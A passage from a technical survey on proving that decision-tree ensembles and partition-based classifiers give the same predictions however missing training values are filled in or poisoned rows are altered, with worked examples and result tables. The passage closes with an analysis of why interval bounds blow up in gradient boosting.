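With n leaves per tree, K trees and d features, an exact search takes at most about n^K or (2Kn)^d steps, whichever is smaller. Neither is practical for a large ensemble, so Chen and colleagues compute a bound instead. Adding up the value of the worst reachable leaf in each tree gives a sound but loose bound, much like counting certified trees. They tighten it by merging a few trees at a time and discarding combinations of leaves whose boxes do not overlap. The user can stop after any round of merging and still have a valid bound. In tests of ordinary boosted ensembles on nine datasets, the largest change the method could prove harmless was, on average, between 66 and 100 per cent of the size of the smallest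 change that alters the prediction.

*Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2020) describes silva, a tool that applies abstract interpretation to a trained ensemble. Silva runs the ensemble on a box of inputs and computes a range for each label's score. It rules out a label if another label's lowest score is above that label's highest score, as in the Naive Bayes test. Using boxes loses no precision when each split tests a single feature. If the prediction is not robust, silva can also produce an altered input that changes it.

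According to *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021), silva stacks the trees so that each leaf of one becomes the root of the next. The stacked tree can have an enormous number of leaves. If silva times out, it returns a sound list of labels that may still be possible. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports tests on ensembles of up to 150 trees of depth ten, in which silva was generally faster than the earlier tool VoTE.

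#### Sensitivity to one feature

Ahmad and colleagues study the broader question of whether any two inputs that differ only in chosen features receive different labels. This can reveal, for example, whether changing only an applicant's sex could ever change a loan decision. They prove that the problem is NP-hard even for one chosen feature and trees of depth three, and leave open whether it is also NP-hard for trees of depth two.

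Counting clauses also shows that deciding whether a chosen feature can change the label is NP-hard at depth two. Each two-variable clause gets a tree that outputs 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. Another tree tests only the chosen feature and outputs ½ − k for one value and −m − 1 for the other. The total is always negative with the second value, and is positive with the first exactly when at least k clauses hold. So the chosen feature can change the label if and only if some assignment satisfies at least k clauses.

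For practical use, Ahmad and colleagues encode the trees as pseudo-Boolean constraints, arithmetic conditions on variables that can be only 0 or 1. They compare their tool with a solver based on more general logical constraints and with Veritas, the tool from *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020), which searches over combinations of overlapping leaves. Veritas either took more than an hour or ran out of memory on the three largest models used to compare it with their tool.

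The table gives some of the sizes and times from these experiments. Because the experiments used different machines and addressed different questions, the figures show only the scale each method can handle.

| Method | Model and task | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Integer program, run by Chen and colleagues | Boosted trees on HIGGS, a physics dataset | 68 minutes per example |
| Clique bounds, Chen and colleagues | The same model | 1.3 seconds per example |
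| Clique bounds, Chen and colleagues | 200 boosted trees, handwritten digits | 12.6 seconds per image |
| silva, run by Calzavara and colleagues | Forest of 101 trees of depth six, about 4,200 digit images | 22,220 seconds in total, with 168 images undecided |
| Pseudo-Boolean constraints, Ahmad and colleagues | 200 boosted trees of depth six, ten features | 16 seconds per feature on average |
| Pseudo-Boolean constraints, Ahmad and colleagues | 100 boosted trees of depth eight, 28 features | 20 minutes per feature on average, over an hour for some |

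Forests tend to be harder to verify than boosted trees. In the experiments in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025), verifying a forest took about ten times as long, and the time grew exponentially with model size.

### Using these tools for missing training data

For a fixed-structure forest with one incomplete row, we can use these tools to answer the training question directly by treating the incomplete row as the input. Its known cells stay fixed, and its missing cells may take any allowed value. In each tree, we relabel t's leaf with the vote that t would receive if the incomplete row were in that leaf, and every other leaf with the vote that t would receive if the row were elsewhere. The relabelled forest's output for a completed version of the row is then the prediction that the original forest would make for t if it were trained with that version.

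After relabelling, tree 1 in the three-row example outputs "−" for a high income and "+" otherwise, tree 2 outputs "−" for a low income and "+" otherwise, and tree 3 always outputs "+". Whether any income makes the relabelled forest output "−" is an ordinary test-input problem. Chen and colleagues' method can be used here because it accepts any box of inputs, including one in which some features are free and the others fixed. The tool silva can be used too, and if it finds an input that changes the output, that input is a filling that changes the prediction for t. The integer program also accepts extra constraints, which could express a link between two gaps, such as a postcode that must match a city.

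With several incomplete rows, the relabelling no longer works directly, because a tree's vote depends on how many of the rows are in t's leaf. An integer program can handle this case. For two labels, we first fill the gaps in the rival's rows with t's values. The program then has one variable for each remaining gap that could be low or high, one for each incomplete row in each tree to record whether the row has left t's leaf, and one for each tree to record whether its vote has changed. A row may leave a leaf only if one of its values fails a test on the path to it, and a tree's vote may change only if enough rows have left. The solver maximises the number of changed votes, and t is robust if that number is too small to overturn the majority.

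These tools all take the splits as given, so none of them covers retraining. With a greedy learner, filling in the missing values differently can produce a different forest. Verifying the forest from one possible world doesn't verify the forests from the others, and verifying each one separately would mean listing the possible worlds again.

### Training forests that are easy to certify

Because verification is computationally hard in general, Calzavara and colleagues restrict the learner to models that an efficient algorithm can verify. They call this approach *verifiable learning*.

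In a *large-spread* forest, any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2k apart, where k is the most an attacker can change each feature. A change to one feature can then cross thresholds in only one tree, so attacks on different trees use different features and can be combined. If the only limit is on the change to each feature, the attacker can carry out all these attacks at once, so counting the robust trees gives an exact answer. If the total change is limited, the algorithm adds up the smallest changes needed to fool a majority of the trees.

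Ordinary forests rarely meet this condition. In Calzavara and colleagues' experiments, any two trees from a standard forest had thresholds too close together, because many trees split on the same important features at the same values. They also proved that picking a large-spread subset of a given size from an existing forest is NP-hard. Their learner therefore adds trees greedily and shifts thresholds that are too close. For larger forests, it can also divide the features into separate groups and train part of the forest on each group.

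On the digit images, their checker verified a large-spread forest of 101 trees in 129 seconds, while silva took 22,220 seconds on an ordinary forest of the same size. Even with ten minutes per image, silva left 166 images undecided. Large-spread forests were also often more robust. Their accuracy was unchanged on the digits, but on a malware dataset it fell from 98 per cent to 88–89 per cent for the larger forests.

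*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, by Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, extends the method to boosted trees. The learner keeps a list of the thresholds it has used and stops later trees from splitting too close to them, which produces a "large-spread" ensemble. When the attacker's change to the input is limited for each feature separately, the checker adds up the worst reachable leaf of each tree, in linear time. With a limit on the total change, the problem is still NP-hard, because the attacker has to choose between trees that need only a small change to manipulate and trees that have a large effect on the score. For the per-feature limit, large-spread ensembles were as accurate as ordinary ones on all three main datasets. Verifying 500 clothing images took 4 seconds, against 3,448 for silva on an ordinary ensemble of the same size, although silva was equally fast or faster on the digits.

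Keeping thresholds apart does not help with missing training cells, because a missing cell can take any allowed value and so can cross every threshold on its feature. An attacker, by contrast, can move a value only a short distance. Two other restrictions would work.

One option is to give each tree its own features, so that a missing cell affects only one tree. If enough trees each vote against a label in some world, a single world can combine the fillings that make them do so, just as the Naive Bayes proof combines rows with different labels. For two labels, counting certified trees is therefore exact whenever each tree's certificate is exact, even if the learner chooses its splits from the incomplete data. If the trees are greedy, with a single split on binary features, and each trains on all the rows, the exact algorithm described earlier certifies each tree exactly, so the whole forest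 can be certified exactly in polynomial time.

This restriction limits the number of trees to the number of features, which was between 8 and 96 in Bian and colleagues' datasets. Trees with few features to choose from may also be less accurate. A compromise is to let trees share features within small groups, and to compute the most votes each group can lose in any single world. The sum of these losses is still exact for two labels, because no missing cell affects more than one group.

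The other restriction is to fix the structure of the forest and allow only one threshold per feature, chosen without looking at the incomplete table. Income, for instance, might be split only at the national median. Every feature is then effectively binary, so the linear-time test applies with any number of trees and missing values. The forest can no longer distinguish more than two levels of a feature, and it also loses accuracy by not learning its splits. Nobody appears to have measured the accuracy of either design on incomplete tables.

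## Ensembles trained on separate parts of the data

Certificates that follow a learner's splits require a lot of computation after a few levels, and in a forest they must also account for missing cells that several trees share. Another family of certificates treats the learner as a black box. The analyst trains each base classifier on its own part of the table and lets the classifiers vote, so changing one row can affect only one vote. This argument holds for any deterministic learner, including trees, boosted ensembles and neural networks.

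### Deep partition aggregation

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the rows into k parts, trains one classifier on each, and predicts the label with the most votes. Suppose an analyst divides a table of 1,000 rows into 50 parts of 20 and trains a tree on each. For the test point t, 38 trees vote "+" and 12 vote "−", a gap of 26. In the worst case, one changed row switches its tree's vote from "+" to "−", which narrows the gap by two. Thirteen such changes bring the vote to 25 to 25, so the prediction withstands any 13 changes if ties go to "+", but only 12 if they go to "−".

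If the winner has a votes and a rival has b, then (a − b)/2 changes, rounded down, are too few for the rival to overtake the winner. A rival that would win a tie counts as having one extra vote. The certificate is the smallest of these numbers over all rivals.

What counts as one change depends on how rows are assigned to parts. Levine and Feizi allow an attacker to add and remove rows, so a row's part must not depend on the other rows. If it depended on position in the table, one new row at the top would shift all the others and could change their parts. They therefore use a hash function, a fixed rule that turns the content of a row into a number, and the remainder after dividing that number by k gives the part. Altering a row can move it from one part to another and so change two votes. Because each altered row can count as two changes, the 13 changes in the example cover only six altered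 rows.

The parts must also stay separate while the data is prepared. Levine and Feizi found that a neural network they had adopted from earlier work scaled its inputs with constants computed from the whole training set, so they had to recompute the constants for each part. Bin boundaries and column averages can cause the same problem in tabular data.

The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each classifier learns from a fraction of the rows. The table gives some of Levine and Feizi's results for neural networks on images of digits (MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column shows how many images can be added or removed with half of the test set still correctly classified and certified.

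| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Splitting the data into more parts raises the largest possible certificate, which is k/2 for k parts, but it also weakens each classifier and narrows the margin of the vote. On the two harder datasets, the weaker classifiers and narrower margins outweighed the higher maximum.

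Two later methods are meant to improve on this scheme. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) divides the rows into smaller buckets and sends each bucket to a fixed number of classifiers. *Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second round of voting, in which every classifier chooses between the two leading labels, but this has no effect when there are only two labels.

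There may be little room for improvement against an attacker. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs about m clean rows to predict t correctly, a table of n rows can tolerate only on the order of n/m poisoned ones. If so, partition aggregation is optimal to within a constant factor, provided it uses the most data-efficient learner. However, the conjecture is about poisoned rows in unknown places, and the positions of missing cells are known.

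### Bagging and the ordinary random forest

A random forest also trains its trees on different selections of rows, but the selections overlap. Bagging means training each classifier on rows drawn at random with replacement and letting the classifiers vote. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) proved in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* that bagging has its own certificate.

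Suppose each classifier trains on s rows drawn from n, and an attacker has altered r rows. A sample avoids all the altered rows with probability (1 − r/n)^s. Let p be the probability that a classifier trained on a random sample votes for the winning label, and q the corresponding probability for the runner-up. The prediction is safe if

1 − (1 − r/n)^s < (p − q)/2

The left side is the share of samples that contain an altered row, and the right side is the share of votes the attacker must change. Jia and colleagues prove that no larger certificate is possible without assumptions about the learner.

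In the example with 1,000 rows, samples of 20 rows and vote shares of 76 and 24 per cent give a certificate of 14 altered rows, close to the 13 votes that can change under partitioning. But p and q are averages over all possible samples, so the analyst must estimate them from a limited number of trees. The certificate therefore holds only with a chosen level of confidence, and allowing for estimation error makes the certificate smaller. On MNIST, Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 images each, and 91.1 per cent of the test images were correctly classified and certified against 100 poisoned training images.

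An ordinary random forest draws as many rows for each tree as the table has, so s = n. A single altered row then appears in about 63 per cent of the samples. The right side of the inequality cannot exceed 50 per cent, so the certificate is zero even when every tree agrees. With unanimous trees, s must be below about 0.69n for the method to certify one altered row. Levine and Feizi note that samples of half the table, which an earlier analysis recommends for accuracy, are also of little use because each row then affects half the ensemble.

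The zero comes from treating the trees as black boxes. Altering one row may leave the votes of most trees trained on it unchanged, but the method has to count all of those votes as changed.

In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) reach a similar conclusion for a fixed set of samples. A certificate that assumes nothing about the learner cannot hold once the altered rows together appear in the training samples of more than half the classifiers. They propose hash bagging, which divides the table into disjoint samples several times, with a different hash function each time, so that no row appears in more than a set number of samples. They also compute how many test predictions one attack could change. This problem is NP-hard because the attacker's best choice of rows depends on all the test points together.

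### Missing cells

When cells are missing, an analyst can see which parts contain incomplete rows, whereas an attacker could choose which rows to change. A part without incomplete rows produces the same classifier in every possible world, so the rule for counting certified trees in a forest applies, with every tree trained on an incomplete row counted as undecided. This rule can certify more predictions than the general rule based on the vote gap. Suppose that 16 of the 50 parts each contain one incomplete row, and that 26 of the remaining 34 trees vote "+" and eight vote "−". The prediction is robust because 26 is greater than 8 + 16, although 16 changes in the worst places could have overturned a vote of 38 to 12 among all 50 trees.

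This works only if the analyst assigns rows to parts by an identifier, such as a customer number, and not by a hash of their content, because different values for a missing cell could send the row to different parts. Content is usually hashed to handle rows being added or removed, which doesn't happen here. With rows assigned by identifier, the certificate holds for any values in the missing cells, including values that the closed-world rule excludes.

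The analyst can also put all the incomplete rows together. Sixteen of them fit into one part of 20, so only one vote is in doubt. This grouping is valid because the pattern of gaps is the same in every world. But that part may be unrepresentative if values tend to be missing for a particular kind of customer.

Neither arrangement works when many cells are missing. With ten features and 20 per cent of cells missing at random, the table in the example has only about 107 complete rows. These fill five parts, leaving the other 45 votes in doubt, so no label is guaranteed to win. If the analyst assigns rows at random to parts of 20 rows each, more than half the parts are likely to have no gaps only when fewer than about 0.35 per cent of cells are missing. Grouping the incomplete rows together raises this limit to about 6.7 per cent, the rate at which half the rows are incomplete.

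Certificates for single trees can raise it further, because a tree that has seen incomplete rows may still vote the same way in every world. Separate rows also make it possible to combine these certificates without any loss. Suppose that, for each part, the analyst knows every label that its tree can predict for t as the gaps in that part vary. To compare a label l with a rival l′, each part counts as

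- −1 if its tree can predict l′,
- 0 if it cannot predict l′ but can predict some label other than l,
- +1 if it always predicts l.

Apart from ties, t has label l in every world exactly when the total is positive for every rival. As with trees that have separate features, a single world can contain the worst filling for every part.

Exact certification of a forest of fixed-structure trees is NP-hard when the trees share rows and their features have three or more values. If each tree has its own rows, the analyst can find the labels that each tree can predict by counting the rows that must or may reach the leaf that gives its prediction, and then add up the results. This takes linear time, O(nd), because the program compares each row with only one path. For greedy trees with a single split, binary features and two labels, the analyst can also certify the ensemble exactly in polynomial time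 by using the exact single-tree algorithm.

### Separate features instead of separate rows

Missing values are often concentrated in a few columns, for example when a clinic offers an expensive test to only some of its patients. Almost every row may then be incomplete even though most columns are complete. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) proposes feature partition aggregation, which trains each classifier on all the rows but a separate subset of the features. Changing a column, even every value in it, can then affect only one vote, so a vote of 38 to 12 tolerates changes to 13 whole columns when ties favour the winner.

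The guarantee also covers changes to the test point t. A column that changes in both the training data and t counts only once, so the same certificate applies if t is also missing values in the incomplete columns.

Suppose a table has 20 features and two labels, with one tree for each feature, and only four columns have gaps. Sixteen votes are certain, and a label needs 11 of them to be safe, however many cells are missing from the four columns. But if every column has gaps, as in most of Bian and colleagues' experiments, every vote is uncertain, and the analyst again needs certificates for the individual trees.

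Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the method with boosted trees from the LightGBM library on two regression datasets, one of weather data with over three million rows and one of house prices in Ames, Iowa. The ensemble predicts the median of its members' outputs, and a prediction counts as correct if it is within 3°C of the true temperature or 15 per cent of the true price. The median stays within this range as long as more than half the outputs are below the upper limit and more than half are above the lower limit, so each limit can be treated as a vote between two labels, above and below.

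| Dataset | Features | Median certified features | Share of correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 128 | 1 | 85.3% |
| Weather | 128 | 4 | 76.1% |
| Ames | 352 | 1 | 84.6% |
| Ames | 352 | 3 | 65.5% |

Certifying a prediction from an ensemble of 21 members took well under a thousandth of a second. Hammoudeh and Lowd compared their method with randomized ablation, which certifies a model by repeatedly hiding random features of the test point. Randomized ablation certified predictions against changes to a median of only one feature on each dataset, and it gives no protection against changes to the training data. It also used linear models, because hiding features does not suit trees.

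Accuracy drops partly because each classifier misses interactions with features outside its own subset. If high income matters only for people over 60, a classifier trained on income but not age cannot learn this. The loss particularly affects trees, which use successive splits to capture such combinations. Hammoudeh and Lowd also allow classifiers to share features, but finding the best certificate is then NP-hard in general.

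### EnsembleCert

Partition certificates assume that one changed row is enough to change a base classifier's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues drop this assumption in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*. Their method, EnsembleCert, accounts for how many wrong labels each base classifier can tolerate. It uses a variant of Levine and Feizi's scheme that assigns rows by their features alone, so a wrong label never moves a row to another part.

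In the vote of 38 to 12, with ties going to "+", an attacker has to change the votes of 14 trees to change the result. Suppose ten of the "+" trees change their vote after one flipped label, and the other 28 only after five. The attack that needs the fewest flips changes those ten trees and four of the others, which takes 10 + 4 × 5 = 30 flips. The ensemble is therefore safe against 29 flips, whereas assuming that one flip can change any tree's vote guarantees safety against only 13.

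With more than two labels, the attacker has more options. Moving a vote from the winner to a chosen rival closes the gap between them by two. Moving a vote from the winner to a third label, or from a third label to the rival, closes the gap by only one but may need fewer flips. Trying every possible set of votes to find the combination that needs the fewest flips takes exponential time.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues simplify the problem by counting only the flips each rival label needs to overtake the original winner, even if a third label ends up ahead of both. The smallest count over all rivals is still correct. If a third label finishes first, the same flips have put it ahead of the original winner too, so it needs no more flips than the rival did.

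The remaining problem is a version of the knapsack problem, in which each part has a few options that each require some number of flips and gain some number of votes. Knapsack problems can be hard when the numbers are large, but here the gap cannot exceed the number of parts. A program can therefore find the fewest flips needed to close each possible gap by adding one part at a time. For K labels and P parts, this takes on the order of K × P² steps.

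The experiments used very wide neural networks, for which tight bounds on the tolerances could be computed. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble with ten parts withstood 219 label flips for the median correctly classified image, and one with 1,000 parts withstood 173. Under the one-flip assumption, an ensemble with ten parts could never be certified against more than five flips. On MNIST, the median was 356 flips with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200.

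These results depend on stable base classifiers. Mohgaonkar and colleagues obtained them with strong regularisation, which limits the influence of individual rows. With weak regularisation, one or a few flips could change a network's vote, so knowing the tolerances helped little, and splitting the data into more parts gave larger certificates. In several comparisons, a single model trained on all the data had a higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of the same kind of model.

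The researchers did not test trees. To use EnsembleCert with trees, an analyst would need the smallest number of label flips that makes each tree predict each rival label, or a lower bound on it. Antidote-P could supply such bounds if the analyst raised the permitted number of wrong labels until the proof failed. The number at which it first fails is a safe lower bound for every rival label. Mohgaonkar and colleagues do the same with a yes-or-no certificate for ordinary neural networks.

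Meyer and colleagues' results for one-split trees on the drug dataset suggest that simple trees could lose some tolerance and still withstand some flips. Trees trained on smaller parts of the data would each tolerate fewer flips, and nobody appears to have measured whether the ensemble would tolerate more overall.

### Hash-partitioned forests

In *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022) train up to 21 random forests on disjoint parts of a table and combine the forests' predictions by voting. They describe this as the first defence for random forests that changes the model instead of cleaning the data.

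Anisetti and colleagues evaluated the ensembles empirically, by damaging training tables at random and measuring the loss of accuracy on untouched test data. They either flipped labels or altered features by setting values to zero, replacing them with values typical of the other label, or moving them out of range. Flipping labels considerably reduced the accuracy of an ordinary forest, and even the smallest ensemble gave protection. Altering features had almost no effect on an ordinary forest.

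The last result is encouraging for analysts who must fill in missing values, since setting a cell to zero is a crude form of imputation. But it describes average accuracy after random changes. Individual predictions may change while the average stays the same, and random changes seldom produce the worst possible imputation.

Their design would also need to assign rows to forests by identifier before it could give certificates for missing cells. It currently groups rows by a hash of their feature values, then deals each group's rows out to the forests in turn to keep the training sets balanced. If a filled cell moves a row to another group, later rows in both groups can end up with different forests, so one cell could affect every vote. A flipped label doesn't move any rows, because the hash ignores labels, so Levine and Feizi's argument still applies to label flips. With 21 forests, it can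 certify a prediction against at most ten flips.

### Differentially private trees

Differentially private learners add randomness to training. A learner is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one row changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 0.01, the probability changes by at most about 1 per cent. Vos and colleagues train differentially private trees with PrivaTree, which chooses splits at random, giving better splits a higher chance, and labels the leaves in a similar way.

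The privacy guarantee also limits the effect of poisoning. If an attacker adds or removes x rows, the probabilities change by a factor of at most e^(xε), so the expected accuracy is at least e^(−xε) times its original value. With ε = 0.01 and 50 changes, this lower bound is about 61 per cent of the original accuracy.

On tabular data, accuracy on clean data is often low. On a telescope dataset with two equally common labels, an ordinary tree of depth four was right 78 per cent of the time. With ε = 0.1, PrivaTree was right 65 per cent of the time, but its guaranteed accuracy fell to 24 per cent when 0.1 per cent of the rows were poisoned. With ε = 0.01, the guaranteed accuracy at that level of poisoning was 53 per cent, but accuracy on clean data was only 58.5 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Vos and colleagues also tested Levine and Feizi's method with 1,000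 trees of depth four. It gave strong guarantees, but it does not provide privacy or a model that people can read.

Actual attacks did less damage than the bounds allow. In one test on handwritten zeros and ones, the attacker added training images of zeros with a small mark in the corner, labelled as ones. With 0.01 per cent of the training set poisoned, an ordinary tree classified almost every marked zero as a one. The private trees misclassified less than 20 per cent of marked zeros on average, even with 1 per cent of the training set poisoned.

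Vos and colleagues bound the average accuracy, but the definition of privacy also gives a bound for a single test point. Suppose there are two labels and, with the gaps filled in one way, 90 per cent of random seeds lead to a tree that predicts "+". Filling r rows differently counts as 2r changes, so the probability of "−" stays below 0.1 × e^(2rε), which is under one half as long as 2rε is less than 1.61. With ε = 0.01, a majority vote over many seeds is then safe for up to 80 incomplete rows. Probably few predictions would be so consistent at that level of privacy, because the trees retain so little accuracy. Vos and colleagues removed the incomplete rows from their benchmark, so their experiments don't show how the method handles gaps.

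### A different model from the one in use

These certificates apply only to the partitioned ensemble and imply nothing about a random forest that an analyst already uses. A vote among 50 trees trained on 20 rows each can give t a different label from a forest whose trees are each trained on most of the table. Bian and colleagues certify Naive Bayes as it is, so an analyst who uses it can learn whether cleaning the data could change its prediction. A partition certificate can answer that question only for an analyst who is willing to use the partitioned ensemble.

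A simpler option for the analyst is to drop every incomplete row. This leaves the same training table in every world, so any deterministic learner gives certifiably robust predictions for every test point. With ten features and 2 per cent of cells missing at random, about 82 per cent of the rows remain. An ordinary forest trained on 820 of 1,000 rows will probably be more accurate than a vote among trees trained on 20 rows each. If the gaps are in a few columns, the analyst can drop those columns instead.

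The basic partition certificate gains little over this. When it certifies a prediction, a vote among only the trees trained on clean parts gives the same label, however the other trees vote. The incomplete rows can therefore affect only the predictions it fails to certify. If single-tree certificates settle some of the doubtful votes, trees trained on incomplete rows can also help decide certified predictions. Whether that would make the ensemble more accurate than a forest trained on the complete rows is an open empirical question.

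## Gradient boosted trees: each tree depends on the ones before

In a random forest, a missing cell affects a tree only if the tree trains on the row that contains it. In gradient boosting, the cell can also affect a tree through the earlier trees' errors on all the other rows.

### The recursion

*XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016) describes what is now one of the most widely used forms of boosting. Of the 29 winning competition entries that Kaggle's blog published in 2015, 17 used the XGBoost library.

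Each training row i has a label y_i and a running score s_i. At the start of each round, the learner computes g_i, the first derivative of the loss with respect to the score, and h_i, the second derivative. For the squared loss ½(s_i − y_i)², g_i = s_i − y_i and h_i = 1. For the log loss, with labels 0 and 1, the learner turns the score into a probability p_i = 1/(1 + e^(−s_i)). Then g_i = p_i − y_i and h_i = p_i(1 − p_i).

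Let G and H be the sums of g_i and h_i over the rows in a leaf. Adding w to the scores of those rows changes the loss by about Gw + ½Hw². The learner adds a penalty of ½λw² to discourage large values, and the total is lowest at

leaf value = −G / (H + λ)

At that value the total equals −½G²/(H + λ), so a split into a left and a right side reduces it by

gain = ½ × [G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) − G²/(H + λ)] − γ

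where γ is a fixed charge for the extra leaf. The learner picks the split with the highest gain. When the tree is finished, it adds η times the value of the row's leaf to each row's score, where η is the step size, and starts the next round.

In the first round all rows have the same score, so with λ = 0 the gain ranks splits exactly as the Gini cost does. Certifying the first boosted tree is therefore the same problem as certifying an ordinary greedy tree, and the new difficulties start in the second round.

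### One missing cell, two rounds

Consider ten rows with two binary features and labels of +1 or −1. One cell is missing.

| Number of rows | A | B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | NULL | 1 | +1 |

The learner uses the squared loss, trees with one split, a step of 0.5, and no penalties (λ = γ = 0). All scores start at zero, and the model predicts "+" for a positive final score. The test point is t = (A = 1, B = 0). With these settings, a leaf's value is the average residual y − s of its rows. Of the two splits, the one with the larger G_L²/H_L + G_R²/H_R has the larger gain, because the rest of the gain is the same for both.

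A wins the first round whether the missing value is 1 (7 to 2) or 0 (3.90 to 2). The table shows what happens next.

| | Missing value is 1 | Missing value is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the leaf A = 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Value of the leaf A = 0 | −1.00 | −0.71 |
| Score of t after one round | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Residual of the two complete "+" rows | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Residual of the "−" row with A = 1 | −1.25 | −1.17 |
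| Residual of the six "−" rows with A = 0 | −0.50 | −0.64 |
| Residual of the incomplete row | 0.75 | 1.36 |
| Second round, total for A | 1.75 | 0.98 |
| Second round, total for B | 1.63 | 1.44 |
| Second split | A | B |
| Value of t's leaf in the second tree | 0.25 | −1.17 |
| Final score of t | 0.38 | −0.42 |
| Prediction | "+" | "−" |

After one round, t is robust because its score is positive in both worlds. But the row with the missing value falls in a different leaf in each world, which changes both leaf values and therefore the residuals of all nine complete rows. The learner then picks a different second split in each world, and the prediction for t changes.

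### Why the path of t is not enough

Antidote, the tool from *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, follows only the path that t takes. In boosting, rows that leave this path can still affect the prediction. Training chooses the second tree's root split using the residuals of all the rows, and each residual depends on the leaf that its row reached in the first tree. In the example, the six "−" rows with A = 0 are never in t's leaf in the first tree, but most of the fall in A's second-round total, from 1.75 to 0.98, comes from their side of the split. A certificate for boosting must therefore bound the value of every leaf that any training row reaches, in every tree but the last.

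How often a changed row alters a split also matters. Lin, Chung and colleagues (2025) measured this on several datasets in *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree*, which presents a method for updating boosted models when rows are added or deleted. Adding or deleting a single row usually left the best split unchanged. When they changed between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the rows, the split that had been second-best usually became the best. In a table with ten features, 1 per cent of the rows are incomplete when only about 0.1 per cent of the cells are missing at random.

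Lin and colleagues also give a condition for a stable split. If a share p of the rows changes, the best split should remain the best when its gain is more than 1/(1 − p) times that of any other split. This can't be a worst-case guarantee. Suppose a split gets all its gain from separating ten unusual rows from 990 others. Deleting those ten rows changes only 1 per cent of the data but removes all the gain. Their system also keeps an old split if it ranks in the top tenth of candidates, and often uses outdated derivatives. These shortcuts make updates fast with little effect on accuracy, but the updated model can differ from the fully retrained one, which a certificate has to cover.

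### Intervals that grow with every round

The kind of interval arithmetic that Antidote uses for split scores does not work for bounding leaf values in boosting, even when every split is fixed.

Consider an example with squared loss, labels of 0 and 1, and the same fixed split in every tree. Two rows of each label are certain to reach t's leaf, and one more of each might. The mean label m in the leaf is therefore between 2/5 and 3/5. The rows in the leaf all start with a score of zero and receive the same updates, so they share a score s. With a step size of 0.5, each round replaces s with s + 0.5(m − s).

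After one round the score is 0.5m, which lies between 0.20 and 0.30. After two rounds it is 0.75m, which lies between 0.30 and 0.45. The interval calculation starts the second round with s in [0.20, 0.30] and m in [0.4, 0.6]. It bounds m − s below by 0.4 − 0.30 = 0.10 and above by 0.6 − 0.20 = 0.40. Adding half of m − s to s then gives a range of 0.25 to 0.50.

| Rounds | True range of the score | Range from intervals |
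|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.25 to 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.35 to 0.53 | 0.20 to 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.38 to 0.56 | 0.06 to 0.88 |

The error comes from treating m and s as unrelated. The score is high only in worlds where the mean label is high, but the intervals combine a high score with a low mean. Subtracting the score therefore widens the range in interval arithmetic, although it should narrow it, because boosting corrects its own errors.

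If the width before a round is w, the width after it is w + η(0.2 + w). After R rounds the width is 0.2((1 + η)^R − 1). With a step of 0.1, a common choice, the width is about 2,756 after 100 rounds. The true width is 0.2(1 − (1 − η)^R), which stays below 0.2.

In this example, rewriting the update as 0.5s + 0.5m, so that s appears only once, gives the exact range. This works only because all the rows in the leaf have the same score. When successive trees group the rows differently, the score of row i becomes s_i + (η/n) × the sum of (y_j − s_j) over the n rows in its current leaf. Only one of the n subtracted scores is the row's own, so collecting terms barely narrows the interval. If all the scores have intervals of equal width, each round multiplies that width by 1 + η(n − 2)/n. For a leaf of 100 rows and a step of 0.1, the factor is 1.098, compared with 1.1 without collecting terms.

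### Scores as formulas

A better remedy is to store each score as a formula in the unknowns that the rows share, and substitute numbers only at the end. In the one-leaf example, the score after R rounds is (1 − (1 − η)^R) × m, and substituting 0.4 and 0.6 for m gives the exact range for any R. In the ten-row example, the unknown is the missing value z, and the first tree's two leaf values are (1 + z)/(3 + z) for A = 1 and −(5 + z)/(7 − z) for A = 0. These formulas preserve the fact that one leaf value falls when the other rises.

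The formulas soon become unwieldy because each uncertain row adds an unknown to the numerator and denominator of a fraction, later rounds nest these fractions, and the log loss adds exponentials. A program must replace the formulas with simpler expressions plus error terms, such as the linear expressions that define zonotopes, and keep the error terms from growing as the intervals did.

Splits that can change make the problem harder still, because a formula holds only for the worlds in which the learner has chosen the same splits so far. In the ten-row example, the final score of t needs one formula for z = 1 and another for z = 0. If two splits remain possible in every round, 100 rounds of one-split trees can produce 2^100 sequences, or more than 10^30. Merging sequences reduces this number but loses track of which splits led to which scores. Even deciding whether a sequence can occur is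 difficult, because the program has to compare gains, which are fractions with squared sums of scores in their numerators.

### Few rounds and small trees

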